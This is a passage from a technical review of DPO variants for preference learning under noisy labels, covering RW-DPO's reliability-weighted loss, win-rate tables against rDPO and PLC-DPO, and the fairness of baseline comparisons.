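The learned scale added almost nothing to the first version and nearly 9 points to the second. In a direct comparison of the two length-normalised policies, the one with the learned scale won 57.7% of the time. On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as judge, the length-corrected win rates were 21.6% with the learned scale, 17.8% with q fixed at 1 and 16.4% for DPO. The learned scale therefore also helped under a second judge, but each figure comes from one training seed.

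### A reliability for each label

In October 2026, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, turned to the labels themselves. Their method, RW-DPO, gives each pair a reliability v between 0 and 1, and the loss becomes

L = −log[v · σ(m) + (1 − v) · σ(−m)] + a penalty for lowering v

At v = 1 this is DPO. At v = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and at v = 0 it counts as if its label were reversed. Small changes in v have large effects on contradicted pairs. For example, if the policy's margin is −3, the push falls from 0.95 at v = 1 to 0.12 at v = 0.8.

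Training begins with ordinary DPO. The algorithm then divides each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins. A label keeps a reliability of 1 if the margin favours it or goes only slightly against it. In the language model experiment, reliability fell once the margin went against the label by more than 0.85 standard deviations. It could not drop below about 0.54, so these labels had less influence but were never reversed.

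Having only one label per pair limits how accurately any method can detect reversed labels. If correct and reversed labels are equally likely, even someone who knew the true rewards would misclassify 27% of labels at a true margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every reversed label requires margins that grow with the logarithm of the number of pairs.

The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs, with up to 30% of the labels reversed at random. The table gives win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels, averaged over three seeds. rDPO corrects the loss for a known overall rate of label errors. PLC-DPO, another 2026 method, uses each pair's margin to estimate whether the label is correct, the label is reversed, or the two responses are tied.

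| Labels reversed | DPO | rDPO | PLC-DPO | RW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | – | 53.8% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 49.4% | 53.7% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 46.6% | 54.2% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 40.0% | 54.0% | 55.1% |

This is the strongest evidence that a rule for individual pairs can protect against label noise, since DPO lost more than 15 points and RW-DPO lost none. It is less clear whether RW-DPO avoided the loss by finding the wrong labels. It flagged only about 30% of them, and with 10% of labels reversed, three-quarters of the labels it flagged had not been reversed. PLC-DPO did equally well, although it placed its corrections no better than chance.

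Both methods give less weight to pairs that the policy misranks, whether or not the label is wrong. That may be enough to improve results, as removing difficult pairs did in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*. It would also explain why both methods beat DPO when no labels were reversed. Higher reward accuracy again did not mean a higher win rate. With 30% of labels reversed, RW-DPO had lower reward accuracy than DPO (61.2% against 65.3%), but its win rate was 21 points higher.

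### Whether the comparisons are fair

β-DPO's results show how much depends on the way researchers set up a baseline. In Rho's experiments it came close to MADPO and so was probably far ahead of DPO. In those of Sun and colleagues it was usually within 2 points of DPO. When Khorasani and colleagues ran it on the 8-billion-parameter model, it won only 9% of comparisons with DPO and wrote responses more than twice as long.

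A difference in how the margin is scaled may have caused that collapse. Sun and colleagues define β-DPO's margin as β₀ · h, where h is the log-ratio difference, while Khorasani and colleagues use h alone. At their β₀ of 0.05, using h alone makes β respond 20 times as strongly for the same α.

Their version of γ-PO has the opposite problem, because their settings adjust each pair's target by less than 0.0001, which makes the method practically DPO. It nevertheless won 54.6% of comparisons against DPO on 800 prompts with the smaller, 1-billion-parameter model (95% interval 51.3% to 57.9%). The interval covers the choice of prompts but not variation between training runs. A method can therefore win about 55% of comparisons in a single run without differing meaningfully from DPO.

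Tuning was also unequal. Rho tried three values of β for every method but also searched MADPO's additional settings. Khorasani and colleagues tuned the target margin and learning rate for their own method, list no search for DPO, and say they did not exhaustively retune the baselines. Luo and colleagues used β = 0.01 throughout, although a larger β might have protected DPO from noisy labels.

None of the main comparisons matched policies by KL divergence, even though several of the rules change the average strength of training as well as its distribution across pairs. On a near tie, MADPO's coefficient of 4 sets the same target log-ratio difference as dividing β by 4. Randomly shuffling the weights among the pairs would be a useful control. If the shuffled version did just as well, the benefit would come from the overall strength or spread of the weights, not from which pairs received them.

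These experiments also don't show that a weighting rule prevents the later fall in judged quality. Rho trained for one epoch and compared the resulting models, as did Sun and colleagues. The main runs by Khorasani and colleagues stopped after 150 updates, about half a pass through the data. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, with 30% of labels reversed, DPO's win rate rose from 26.4% after the first epoch to 34.5% after the second, so there was no fall to prevent. RW-DPO reached a higher win rate, but longer runs would be needed to show whether its win rate also declines later.

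### Matching the rule to the noise and the model

The best weight for a preference pair depends on the kind of label noise as well as the amount. Suppose random mistakes reverse 20% of labels, and an accurate reward model contradicts a particular label. If the reward margin between the two responses is 5, the chance that a mistake reversed the label is 97%. If the margin is 0.5, the chance is 29%, because raters often choose a slightly worse response without making a mistake. It therefore makes sense to put less weight on labels that the reward model contradicts by a large margin when the noise comes from random reversals, and on the labels of near ties when it comes from close calls.

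The following conditions come from the formulas and results above. No study has compared all of these rules across noise levels and model sizes.

| Rule | Should help when | Likely to do harm when |
|---|---|---|
| MADPO | Most wrong labels are close calls, and the reward model is more accurate than a single rater | Labels on clear cases are reversed, or the reward model is weak |
| γ-PO and AlphaDPO | Wrong labels are mostly near ties, and the policy already ranks clear cases well | The policy is confident for bad reasons, such as length |
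| AMaPO | Labels are clean, and the model is able to learn the difficult pairs | Many labels are wrong, or the model is too small for the task |
| Uncertainty-normalised margins | Raters recorded how strong their preferences were, and some recognisable kinds of prompt are noisier than others | The pilots fail on prompts that are difficult but have reliable labels |
| RW-DPO | Many labels are reversed on pairs that the policy can already judge | Correct labels contradict a mistaken policy |

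The model's ability matters most for rules that rely on the policy's own margins. A weak policy contradicts many correct labels, so RW-DPO would give less weight to the examples that could correct it. RW-DPO's flags became more accurate in the second epoch as the policy improved, but at best half of them were right. A stronger model should produce fewer false flags and can also learn more of the difficult pairs that AMaPO emphasises. With a small model and noisy labels, removing the most difficult pairs is safer.
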